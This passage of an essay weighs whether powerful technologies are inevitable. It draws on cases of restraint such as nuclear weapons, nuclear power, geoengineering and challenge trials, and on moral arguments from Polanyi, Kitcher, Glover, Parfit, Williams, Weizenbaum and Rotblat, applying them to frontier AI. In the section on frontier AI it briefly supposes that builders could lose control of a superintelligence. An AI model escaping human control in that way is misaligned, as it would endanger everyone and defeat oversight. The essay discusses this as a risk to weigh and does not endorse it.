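| Mirror bacteria | At least ten years away | Some researchers | Leading researchers | No known project | Slow progress towards one |
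| Frontier AI | Ready for the next model; unknown for superintelligence | Investors and over a billion users, though most Americans want it slower | Company directors and investors | Rapid development with short delays | Still open |

Technical readiness is a poor guide to which of these technologies people built. Demand is a better one, if we include demand from governments. Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb before anyone knew how to make one. Laboratories have been able to clone human embryos since 2013, but no cloned child is known to exist.

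Seven cases are too few to prove this, and they are all famous. People tend to remember a technology because it was built or because there was a public fight over it.

### Technologies that people forget

Matthijs Maas, who studied AI governance at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, surveyed technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes the survey. In a forum comment, he put the total at about 160 candidate cases and said that many needed much more analysis.

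Some technologies were delayed or abandoned. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Edward Teller planned a bomb with a thousand times the yield of the Mike test, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon meant to spread radioactive material. A Soviet committee stopped an early version of the internet.

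Maas thinks two biases make us underestimate how common such cases are, so that technology looks more inevitable than it was. Weapons that were never built get much less attention than those that arms control failed to stop. And when a government gives up a technology, people later tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that the government would have raced to build it if it had.

Maas's list has the opposite bias from Ogburn and Thomas's. They searched for inventions made more than once, and he searched for technologies that did not arrive, so we can't use either list to estimate how often these outcomes occur. To get a rate, we would also need to count the technologies that people tried and failed to stop.

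Many of Maas's cases may not be restraint, which means holding back from something that seems feasible and useful. His cases even include DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative. He accepts that people dropped some technologies because they looked unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and others because of political infighting. He finds only a few cases in which worries about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure seem to have been decisive.

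A determinist could therefore exclude much of the list. But to exclude a technology because it was unprofitable, the determinist has to admit that a technology gets built only if someone wants it. Only the failure of technologies that did not work does not weaken the argument from momentum.

### Three expensive refusals

The research group AI Impacts used a stricter definition. For AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a case counts only if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology and held back because of harms that would mostly have fallen on others. Jeffrey Heninger studied three candidates. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists what he thought people gave up, to the nearest power of ten:

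| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups blocked the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, after accidents and local protests |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during Covid-19 | Ethics committees answer for harm they allow, not for harm from delay |

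**Geoengineering** here means spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, which a large country could afford alone. Before 2006, publishing on the subject was taboo among scientists, and only one or two papers appeared each year. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen then broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 a year. But neither of the two outdoor experiments that researchers proposed between 2010 and early 2023 went ahead, because most climate scientists were opposed and environmental groups campaigned against them. Governments won't use the method until somebody has shown that it is safe, but opponents block the experiments that could help show this, partly because its safety is still unproven.

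The trillions are the benefit to the whole world. Heninger estimates that one large country would have a net gain of around $10 billion a year, which is a much smaller incentive.

**Nuclear power** is the best natural experiment of the three, because countries with the same physics made different choices. France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors, under a plan its government announced in the 1970s without parliamentary debate. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government tried to bring nuclear power back, 94% of voters rejected the plan. The United States never banned nuclear power, but its safety rules became stricter and kept changing. Reactors begun there in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s.

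AI Impacts estimates the American loss by supposing nuclear power replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, or about 800 million megawatt-hours a year. If nuclear power were $20 cheaper per megawatt-hour, this would save $16 billion a year, and cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 early deaths. These figures are generous, because coal supplied only about 20% of the country's electricity by 2022 and the $20 saving assumes that American reactors could cost far less to build than they do. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, it would save about 2,000 lives and hardly any money.

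In a **challenge trial**, researchers vaccinate volunteers and deliberately infect them, instead of waiting for people to catch the disease. The first Covid-19 challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that earlier trials would have brought approval forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. The essay *A bioethical case against using human challenge trials for COVID-19* (2021) argues that they might not have saved any time, and that conventional trials had already produced vaccines at unprecedented speed. If the higher estimates are close to right, restraint was a terrible mistake.

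Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, gives the main reason to doubt that these cases show people resisting temptation: it isn't clear who could have captured the value. A vaccine company would not have earned much more by finishing a month earlier, and people who breathe cleaner air do not pay the nuclear plant for it. The three cases show that societies can forgo huge benefits that are spread across many people, but they are weaker evidence about what a company will do when it expects to keep the profits.

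Restraint can also reinforce itself, the reverse of Hughes's technological momentum. Until about 1970, construction costs fell by a constant fraction with each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity, as happens with many technologies. When countries built fewer plants, engineers learned less, so reactors stayed expensive and were easier to reject.

### Countries that gave up the bomb

Even nuclear weapons, the test of restraint that Barnett and colleagues prefer, spread much less than people expected. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired weapons they could deliver. So about two-thirds of the countries that considered the bomb never got it. South Africa later dismantled the weapons it had built, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up those they inherited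 from the Soviet Union.

Some of these programmes were never close to success. *Nuclear Decisions* (Koch 2023) describes how Japanese scientists told their officers that a bomb would take too long to build and that the Americans must be facing the same obstacles. The army closed its project in June 1945, less than a month before the first American test. The scientists may have been right that a bomb would take Japan too long, but they were badly wrong about the Americans.

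Sweden is a better example of restraint, because it could have built a bomb. Cole's *Atomic Bombast* attributes its decision not to build one to a mix of international, domestic and cultural considerations. South Korea and Taiwan both faced dangerous neighbours but still stopped their nuclear weapons programmes, under what *Nuclear U Turns* calls tremendous pressure from the United States.

Koch also argues that nuclear weapons have substitutes. A government that feels threatened can buy conventional arms, sign a defence pact, or develop enough nuclear technology to build a bomb later if it has to. She finds that a full-speed race to the bomb has been the exception for most of the nuclear age, and that the threats a country faces do not predict its pace well. India slowed down in the 1970s even though China and Pakistan were making progress, and South Africa raced even though it was far stronger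 than its neighbours.

However, an alliance with the United States is a substitute only because the United States has nuclear weapons. The abandoned programmes show that a technology can stop spreading. They do not show that everyone can refuse to build it in the first place, which takes only one builder to undo. Suppose that each capable country independently had a 68% chance of holding back, the share in Bleek's count. The chance that all of them would hold back is 0.68ⁿ for n countries:

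- three countries: 31%
- five countries: 15%
- ten countries: 2%

Real decisions are not independent. A treaty or a powerful ally can lead many countries to hold back together, and a rival's test can push several towards building the technology. The calculation still shows why the number of capable builders matters so much.

Much of this restraint could still turn out to be delay. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, credits the United States with creating a political climate in which countries preferred to do without the bomb, and warns that some may change their minds if conditions change. Nuclear power is already reviving. In the AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry*, campaigners against the revival attribute it almost entirely to new demand for electricity from AI companies. Still, even temporary restraint can last a long time, and Sweden has now gone more than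 fifty years without a bomb.

### The trouble with electric cars

It can be very hard to explain an outcome even when nobody disputes what happened. Around 1900 electric cars sold about as well as petrol cars in the United States, and then they nearly disappeared. Maas lists this as a case of cultural preference, because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring.

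Battery limitations and ideas about masculinity are hard to separate as explanations for why early electric cars failed. Some would attribute the failure to engineering alone, because batteries were heavy and held little energy, and electric cars became practical only with the lithium-ion battery. But the engineering also affected who people thought the cars were for. They were seen as women's cars partly because they made short trips and did not need cranking by hand. If more men had wanted one, manufacturers might also have spent more on batteries.

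Britain's electric milk floats fit the battery and cultural explanations equally well. Milkmen drove them for decades on short rounds with many stops, where range did not matter, and buyers did not choose them to look dashing.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who then directed frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that people usually exaggerate how far early choices can lock in a worse technology. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that early investment might have brought practical electric cars forward by five or ten years. That seems more believable than the idea that fashion delayed electric cars by a century, although it is also a guess.

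### Competition as the mechanism

Dafoe's main contribution is to give determinism a mechanism that does not depend on the science. He accepts the historian's image of technology as an open door, and adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". His argument has three steps:

1. A new technology appears, and each group can use it or ignore it.
2. One group uses it in a way that brings wealth or military power.
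3. The other groups must then copy it, or they lose resources to the group that did.

A technology can spread even if nobody likes it and it doesn't make life better. Farming may have left the typical person less healthy for thousands of years, but it spread because farmers outnumbered their neighbours who did not farm.

Dafoe's clearest example is Japan, which could refuse firearms only as long as stronger countries left it alone. The Tokugawa rulers brought the country's gunmakers under central control and, by his account, paid them not to make guns until the skill was lost. This lasted about two centuries. In 1853 an American fleet arrived with steamships and heavy cannon to demand trade, and within 15 years a revolution had begun to modernise the country.

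Dafoe uses the tides to explain why historians miss this. Someone who studies ripples will find that wind and thrown stones cause them, and may laugh at a colleague who says the moon moves the sea, though both are right at different scales. Similarly, scholars who read the minutes of meetings find people making choices, while those who compare centuries find that the more powerful technologies usually spread.

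This is a much better argument than the one from scientific momentum, and it fits our cases well. Neither Concorde nor cloning children gave anyone power over those who went without, so others didn't have to follow. The argument also explains why the hydrogen bomb, which did give such power, was harder to refuse.

It has limits, though. Selection can be extremely slow. Japan's restraint lasted two centuries, which would be long enough for anyone who wants time to make AI safe. Dafoe agrees that military competition has weakened in modern times. He also points out that people usually respond to competition before it reaches them, by imagining what a rival will do. But what they imagine may be wrong, as the belief in a German atomic bomb was. Koch's findings on India and South Africa suggest that governments often don't respond to threats as the theory predicts. Rivals can also agree to change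 what they compete over, which is the purpose of arms control.

### Where frontier AI fits

Five features appear repeatedly in the cases where people held back:

| Feature that favours restraint | Where it helped | Hydrogen bomb in 1950 | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few capable builders | Mirror bacteria | Yes, two countries | Partly; a few companies lead, with others months behind |
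| Costly and visible steps | Nuclear power | Yes; other countries could detect a test | Partly; data centres are easy to see, but their work is not |
| No early profit | Mirror bacteria, human cloning | Yes | No; the leading companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year |
| Close substitutes | Supersonic airliners | Partly; large atomic bombs | Partly; existing models for many tasks, nothing for full automation |
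| Public aversion | Human cloning, nuclear power in Italy | No; 73% of Americans were in favour | Partly; most Americans want it slower, but many use it |

The hydrogen bomb had at least three of these features and the United States still built it, mainly because the government feared that the Soviet Union would build one first. We shouldn't simply count features, because fear of a rival can outweigh several of the others.

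Technologies have also tended to be built when they offered a large advantage over anyone who refused to build them, when a sponsor could pay without many people's approval, and when jobs and investments already depended on them. Truman could pay for the bomb this way, but the backers of the American airliner in the end could not pay for theirs. Existing jobs and investments kept Concorde going. Frontier AI has all three features, along with the fear of a rival. In 2022, Maas similarly judged that the features behind past restraint were weak or absent in AI.

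Frontier AI most resembles the hydrogen bomb in the rivalry between countries. In both cases, people argued that a hostile country would go ahead, and those in the lead knew only partly how far behind that country was. Scientists in both fields also called for limits on their own work.

The differences between these cases and frontier AI are at least as important. Only a government could buy a hydrogen bomb, so one president's refusal would have stopped the American programme. AI companies have millions of customers, and each improvement brings in money for the next. Early profit is probably the largest obstacle to restraint, and it was absent in the case of mirror bacteria, where nobody had to give up revenue to leave them unbuilt.

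AI is also much harder to divide into parts. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) contrast narrow inventions such as nuclear weapons with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer, which they think may change warfare more profoundly. Oppenheimer's committee could recommend boosters and reject the Super. A model that writes software for a hospital may also be able to break into a hospital's computers, so it is harder to reject one use and keep the others.

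Checking on rivals is also harder with AI. A hydrogen-bomb test is hard to hide, but Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI model may look like one updating a search engine. Inspectors inside the building could tell the difference, but they would need permission to enter.

BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* adds that more nuclear weapons are of much less value once a country has enough to be sure of striking back after an attack. AI has no obvious point at which further improvement stops being useful, so a country with a good model may still want a better one.

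Two differences between frontier AI and the hydrogen bomb favour restraint. First, the most advanced AI now depends on a few companies that spend billions of dollars on chips and buildings, which a government can find and regulate. Second, a superintelligence could make its own plans, unlike a bomb, and its builders could lose control of it. If American and Chinese leaders both believe they could lose control, each has a selfish reason to be careful that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had in the same form in 1950.

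But restraint may also have to work better than it ever has. Korzekwa notes that the danger from most technologies grows with the amount people build, so two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one. Stopping half of them removes about half the risk. Restraint kept the bomb from two-thirds of the countries that considered it, but that success rate would not be nearly enough if a single uncontrolled AI system could endanger everyone.

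## Whether inevitability would justify building

Even if somebody will build a dangerous technology whatever anyone now decides, that alone doesn't make it right for us to build it. The argument also needs a moral premise, usually one of three: that scientists should be free to follow their research wherever it leads, that refusing changes nothing, or that people will die if we wait.

### Science governing itself

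In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the classic defence of scientific freedom, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi compares research to a giant jigsaw puzzle. If each helper works alone on a share of the pieces, few of those pieces will fit together. If one person directs everybody, the team can do only what that person thinks of. The helpers work fastest in sight of one another, because whenever someone fits a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. Polanyi thought that scientists coordinate in the same way, by reading each other's results, and that central direction would bring progress almost to a standstill.

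Polanyi also thought nobody could steer science towards useful ends, because nobody can foresee its uses. In January 1945 a BBC panel programme asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have, and neither man could think of any. Within months the atomic bomb had exploded, releasing energy as Einstein's equation describes. Polanyi concluded, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it."

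Polanyi's argument supports determinism less than it seems to, because he accepted that people can stop whole branches of science. He mentioned that the Soviet Union had halted genetics for 25 years.

Polanyi's argument from ignorance also doesn't extend to building. Einstein could not have foreseen the bomb when he worked on relativity, but in January 1945 thousands of people at Los Alamos were working almost entirely on building it. A group designing a particular technology usually has a fair idea of what it is for. Polanyi was defending academic research, and said he had set aside the work of industrial and government laboratories. Frontier AI companies don't fit his model well either, since it requires scientists to see one another's work and the companies keep many of their methods secret. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, thinks we should take Polanyi's warnings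 about economic influence on science seriously, though he would moderate Polanyi's main conclusions.

Inquiry cannot be separated from building when researchers can only answer a question by building the technology. Oppenheimer's committee thought that only a full explosion could show whether a design for the Super worked, and AI developers learn much of what a larger model can do by training one. In such cases a ban on building may also be a ban on knowledge, as a defender of free inquiry could argue. But the experiment would carry some of the technology's risks, and curiosity does not entitle researchers to endanger people who never agreed to take part.

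### Who should set the agenda

The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks research can be wrong even when the experiments harm nobody. In *What Kinds of Science Should Be Done?*, he imagines research that reveals how to make vast explosions from ingredients anyone can buy. Even if the researchers respected everybody's rights, he thinks they should not do it, because the result would probably increase suffering without any gain to make up for it.

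Kitcher agrees with Polanyi that satisfying curiosity is good in itself, but he points out that most truths are not worth knowing. There are infinitely many facts about an hour in the room where you are sitting, and hardly any of them matter. Which truths are significant depends on the questions people care about, so scientists can't say that nature sets their agenda. Nor does curiosity have absolute priority over urgent needs. *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science* (Keren, 2013) cites the related complaint that only about 10% of spending on health research goes to the diseases that cause 90% of the world's burden of illness.

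In *Scientific Research–Who Should Govern?*, Kitcher (2007) proposes choosing research through a form of democracy that avoids a "tyranny of ignorance". He rejects both the autonomy of science and faith in markets. In his ideal, which he calls well-ordered science, people with different preferences learn what each line of research might achieve, listen to one another and revise their views. Impartial experts then estimate the chances of success, an arbitrator draws up possible agendas, and the group votes. Governments need not hold such meetings, but their decisions should match what the meetings would have decided.

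By this standard, a poll finding that most Americans think AI is developing too fast doesn't settle the matter, because the respondents haven't been through anything like this process. The investors who pay for AI haven't been through it either.

Keren objects that imaginary voters are a poor guide for real institutions because we are not very good at predicting what they would choose. He adds that valuing democracy doesn't commit us to deciding everything democratically. If people have property rights, for example, a majority should not decide how everyone uses their property. In *Science's Social Responsibility*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the philosopher Dale Jamieson suspects Kitcher of assuming that his ideal voters would share his concern for the worst off, when they might instead choose cosmetics over cosmology.

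These are good objections to Kitcher's procedure, but they don't show that builders may do as they like. Keren himself says that property rights hold only within certain constraints, and a person's right to use his land doesn't let him store explosives next to a school.

One can agree with Polanyi about inquiry and with Kitcher about use. Longino (2022), in *Science and the Common Good*, notes that Kitcher would put research agendas and applications under public control, but not methods. A more cautious policy would leave most of the agenda to scientists and give the public a say over applications. Physicists could then study fusion freely while elected leaders decided whether to build a fusion bomb. The 1949 committee made a similar distinction when it supported boosters but opposed the Super. Weinberg's external criteria also let outsiders judge what the science is for.

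### What one refusal changes

The replacement argument doesn't depend on the value of knowledge. In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examines the argument through the case of a scientist who is offered a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did this work, but if he turns the job down, somebody else will take it.

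Glover judged acts largely by their consequences, and he thought this argument was very hard to challenge for anyone who does. He accepted that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but he thought people claim to make no difference far too easily. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the paper, explains two of the mistakes he had in mind.

One is a "size illusion". If a donation to famine relief saves one person, it makes an enormous difference to that person, but the donor concludes that it won't make a significant difference to anyone because it won't end the famine.

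Glover illustrates the other mistake with a hundred bandits who steal lunch from a hundred villagers, each of whom has a plate of 100 baked beans. If each bandit takes one villager's plate, each has plainly done harm. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, no villager notices the loss of any single bean, but all the villagers still go hungry and every bandit still leaves with 100 beans. Glover concludes that when many tiny contributions add up to a harm, we should count each as a fraction of the harm and not as zero.

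Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher who discussed these problems with Glover, took up a harder case in which one person's act changes nothing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If this excused them both, nobody would have done anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it does no harm by itself.

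### Five developers

We can apply this to AI with some invented numbers. Suppose five developers are building a dangerous system, and the chance of a disaster is 10%. If one of them withdraws and the other four continue, the chance falls to 9.8%, a difference of 0.2 percentage points. A developer who says that leaving would change nothing and a critic who says it would remove the whole 10% are both wrong.

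Even a reduction of 0.2 percentage points in the probability of a disaster can matter a great deal. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people on Earth, that reduction would save 16 million lives on average.

The next table shows how the risk might change as more developers withdraw. In the gradual case, each withdrawal reduces the risk by a little more than the one before, while in the strict case the full risk remains as long as one developer continues.

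| Developers still building | Chance of disaster, gradual case | Chance of disaster, strict case |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 9.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 10% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 6% | 10% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

In the strict case, each of the five developers can correctly say that its own withdrawal would achieve nothing while the others continue. Together they are responsible for the entire risk, like the two gunmen. In the gradual case, each can claim to be responsible for only 0.2 points, or 1 point in total. No developer counts the other 9 points, because they depend on what the developers do together.

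Dividing the risk equally, at 2 points per developer, may be a reasonable way to assign blame afterwards, but it is a bad guide to what one developer should do now, because that developer would still remove only 0.2 points if it left on its own.

What a developer should do depends on whether others might follow. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that its withdrawal persuades the other four to stop, and that otherwise they all carry on. In the gradual case the average reduction is

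0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.18 points

This is about six times the benefit of leaving if nobody could be persuaded. Glover made a similar point about people who refuse to go along with the powerful, writing that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". He also described spirals in which one person's choice can have much larger effects than it first seems, such as when a political party loses supporters because it has already lost supporters.

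A developer that can't persuade anyone by leaving can still offer to stop if the others do. It loses little if they refuse, and in the strict case the offer may be the only thing that could help. A company that says it would stop if others stopped, but never tries to arrange this, is using the replacement argument as an excuse.

In the 1790s, defenders of the British slave trade warned that France and other rivals would take it over if Britain gave it up. They were partly right, because Portuguese and Spanish traders continued for decades after Britain abolished its trade in 1807. Hardly anyone now thinks this made it permissible for British merchants to sell people. Some acts wrong their victims so badly that other people's willingness to do them is no defence. It is less clear whether building a risky AI system is an act of this kind, because the developers don't intend the harm and it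 may never happen.

Being replaceable can also be a reason to leave. Parfit describes a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people can save them by standing on a platform. I could be the fourth, or I could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If I go, a fifth person will take my place. I should go, because then all 110 people will live. An engineer who says that someone equally good would fill her job at an AI company is therefore giving a reason to look for useful work that nobody else would do.

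### The careful builder

The best defence of joining a race is that somebody will build the technology, but a careful builder can affect how safely it happens. According to Obsolete, people inside AI laboratories reason this way about AGI, believing that if they don't build it, someone else will do so less responsibly.

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist called George who needs work and is offered a job in a laboratory for chemical and biological weapons. George hates such weapons, but if he refuses, a keener man will take the job and push the research faster. If only the consequences matter, George should probably accept. Williams objected that George would then have to give up commitments central to his life because of what another man would do.

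Whether or not Williams is right, George would reduce the harm by working more slowly than his replacement. An AI company that wants to set the industry's safety standards usually needs models that are among the best in the world, so it has to work fast. George's example therefore does more to justify a reluctant employee's work than a frontier company's.

The careful builder's defence needs several things to be true:

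- The builder must be more careful than whoever would really take its place. Its staff may have the worst rival in mind, when an average one would get most of the customers and researchers.
- Its care must survive competition. Anthropic's promise to pause did not, though the company later delayed some models anyway.
- Its presence must not speed up the race so much that this outweighs its caution.
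- Outsiders must be able to check all this, because most builders will think of themselves as careful.

Suppose a company's caution lowers the chance of disaster by 0.5 percentage points, but the extra competition makes its rivals hurry, which raises the chance by 1 point. Even if the company is safer than all its rivals, its presence makes disaster 0.5 points more likely overall.

This is a real possibility for AI. The founders of OpenAI, and later those of Anthropic, may have been sincere, but each group added another strong competitor. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong.

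If all the conditions hold, though, the defence is good. A company that makes a disaster less likely than it would otherwise be has done something valuable, even if everyone stopping would have been better. But we would have to show that the particular company does this, and "someone will build it anyway" is only the first step in showing it.

### The cost of waiting

A different reason for building a technology is the good it would do, such as the medical cures that Barnett and colleagues expect from full automation. Silk (2023) reports in *Should AI Development Be Stopped?* that Geoffrey Hinton also thinks development should continue because AI can do "wonderful things".

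Delay could do enormous harm. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would soon prevent half of these deaths, an assumption made purely for illustration, a year's delay would lead to about 30 million more deaths. Regulators who approve a good drug late also let people die, and those deaths are just as real even though nobody knows which patients the drug would have saved.

But the same arithmetic can support waiting. If the extra year reduced the chance of a disaster that kills eight billion people by more than about 0.4 points, it would save more lives than it cost:

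30 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.375%

Anyone who also values the lives of future generations would accept a delay for an even smaller reduction in risk. But a year's delay would lose the 30 million lives and gain nothing if nobody did useful safety work in that time. Whether a delay is right therefore depends on how likely the cures are, how large the danger is and what people would do with the time, all of which are very uncertain.

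This argument does not depend on scientific momentum. It would be just as strong if only one laboratory in the world could build the technology, but it would fail if the technology did nothing for patients, however ready the science was. Readiness matters only because a technology has to work before anyone can benefit from it.

Inevitability weakens the case for building sooner. If others would build the technology just as soon without us, our work neither saves nor harms anyone. Barnett and colleagues avoid this problem by saying that people can bring the date forward. But then the people who do so are responsible for any harm that comes from arriving early, as well as for the earlier cures. That harm could include a disaster that another year of safety research would have prevented.

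Justifying a technology by its benefits also gives us a way to choose which technologies to build. If the aim is to cure disease, an AI system that designs drugs may deliver many of the cures with less danger than one that can replace every worker. Barnett and colleagues could reply that fully automated research would produce cures much faster, and they may be right. We would still have to compare the two systems and ask what the same money could do for the neglected diseases in Kitcher's example.

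A dying patient may reasonably consent to a dangerous treatment, because the patient both runs the risk and gets the benefit. With a technology that could kill everyone, the people who want the cure would be imposing the risk, without consent, on billions of others, including healthy children who have little to gain from haste.

### Weizenbaum on conscience

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a therapist. He was disturbed when people confided in it. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* recounts that his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. He spent much of the rest of his life criticising his own field.

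In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) asked whether governments and large corporations would use new computer systems mainly against people. He thought that to answer by calling the systems inevitable was "to surrender one's humanity". In his view, that answer had to rest either on a belief that society had already lost control of technology or on the "thoroughly immoral position" that someone else would build the systems anyway.

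In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". He argued that it takes responsibility away from everyone who believes it, and objected, "But in fact there are actors." The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* quotes the passage.

This claim is about why people find the idea attractive, and it doesn't prove the idea false. A doctor may be relieved to learn that a patient would have died whatever the doctor did, and that may also be true. But people have good reason to check a belief more carefully when it excuses them. Glover similarly worried that, even if an act that makes no difference is permissible, people who learn this may use it to excuse terrible behaviour that does make a difference. He considered whether it would be better to keep the idea secret.

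Researchers who refuse to build a technology can be wrong about it, just as those who build it can. Weizenbaum misjudged one of his own examples, speech recognition, which he suspected people would use mainly to spy on private conversations. Governments have used it for surveillance, but it also lets people dictate messages and gives deaf people captions. If every computer scientist had refused to work on it, people would have lost those benefits.

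Weizenbaum would probably have answered that consequences are not all that matters. He had heard a university official defend an unpopular decision by asking what good a moral stand would have done, and replied that the good of a moral act lies in the act itself. He and Glover differ most over refusals that would change nothing. Glover would see little reason to refuse in such a case, while Weizenbaum thought that taking part would still corrupt the person who did so.

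The Convivial Society usefully adds that some people bear more responsibility than others because they have more power. It cites universities that require students to learn to use AI, which makes the technology's spread look inevitable to the students. These students can do little about the future of AI, but the head of an AI company can do much more and so has less right to speak as if nobody were in charge.

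### Rotblat's departure

When Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, came to Los Alamos, he justified building the atomic bomb by the threat of a German one. In a 1985 explanation quoted by Miller (2005) in *leaving manhatten project*, he said he had persuaded himself that only an Allied bomb, and the threat to retaliate with it, could stop Germany from using one. He never meant anyone to use the Allied bomb, even against the Germans.

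*Rotblat Account* describes how this reason ceased to hold. By Rotblat's recollection, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Late that year it became clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not build a bomb. Many others had also joined out of fear of a German bomb, and Rotblat later described why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right before they joined any debate about using the bomb. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others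 agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

Ending the war sooner was a serious reason to stay at Los Alamos, and staying for it was not obviously wrong. But the scientists who adopted this new reason had to judge it separately, because the argument that brought them there no longer applied. An argument from rivalry should no longer count once the rival is gone, and Rotblat was unusual in leaving on those grounds.

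His departure didn't stop or visibly slow the bomb, which the Americans first tested less than seven months later. It couldn't persuade his colleagues either, because security officers made him promise to keep his reasons to himself. They had accused him of planning to take atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, and they insisted on the promise even though he showed that their evidence was worthless. He agreed to say he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. By contrast, Jacob Coxon gave a public warning when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

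The usual argument against leaving a project is that those who leave give up their influence. Someone inside knows what is happening, can argue for safer choices and may be present for important decisions. Rotblat lost all of this by leaving. If every careful scientist leaves, the remaining staff may also be those least likely to object.

But staying doesn't guarantee influence. In June 1945, Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on an uninhabited place before using it against Japan. The government bombed Hiroshima without a demonstration. An insider also advances the project through her daily work, even though she may never get a chance to change its course. An employee who stays to influence the project should be able to say which decisions she expects to affect and what would convince her that she had failed.

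Rotblat gained a different kind of influence by leaving. He turned to medical physics because he wanted to decide for himself how people would use his work. He also organised the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition that explained the good and bad sides of nuclear energy to the British public. His work with Bertrand Russell led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists met to discuss the nuclear threat. In 1995 Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear arms in international affairs. His time at Los Alamos probably made people more willing to listen to him, so his later influence depended on having worked there as well as on leaving. Most people who resign won't win a Nobel Prize, and Rotblat's came half a century after he left.

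Forty years after leaving the Manhattan Project, Rotblat wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently if the same situation arose, because moral ideas seem to be abandoned once a war begins. He thought it was more important to prevent the situation from arising.
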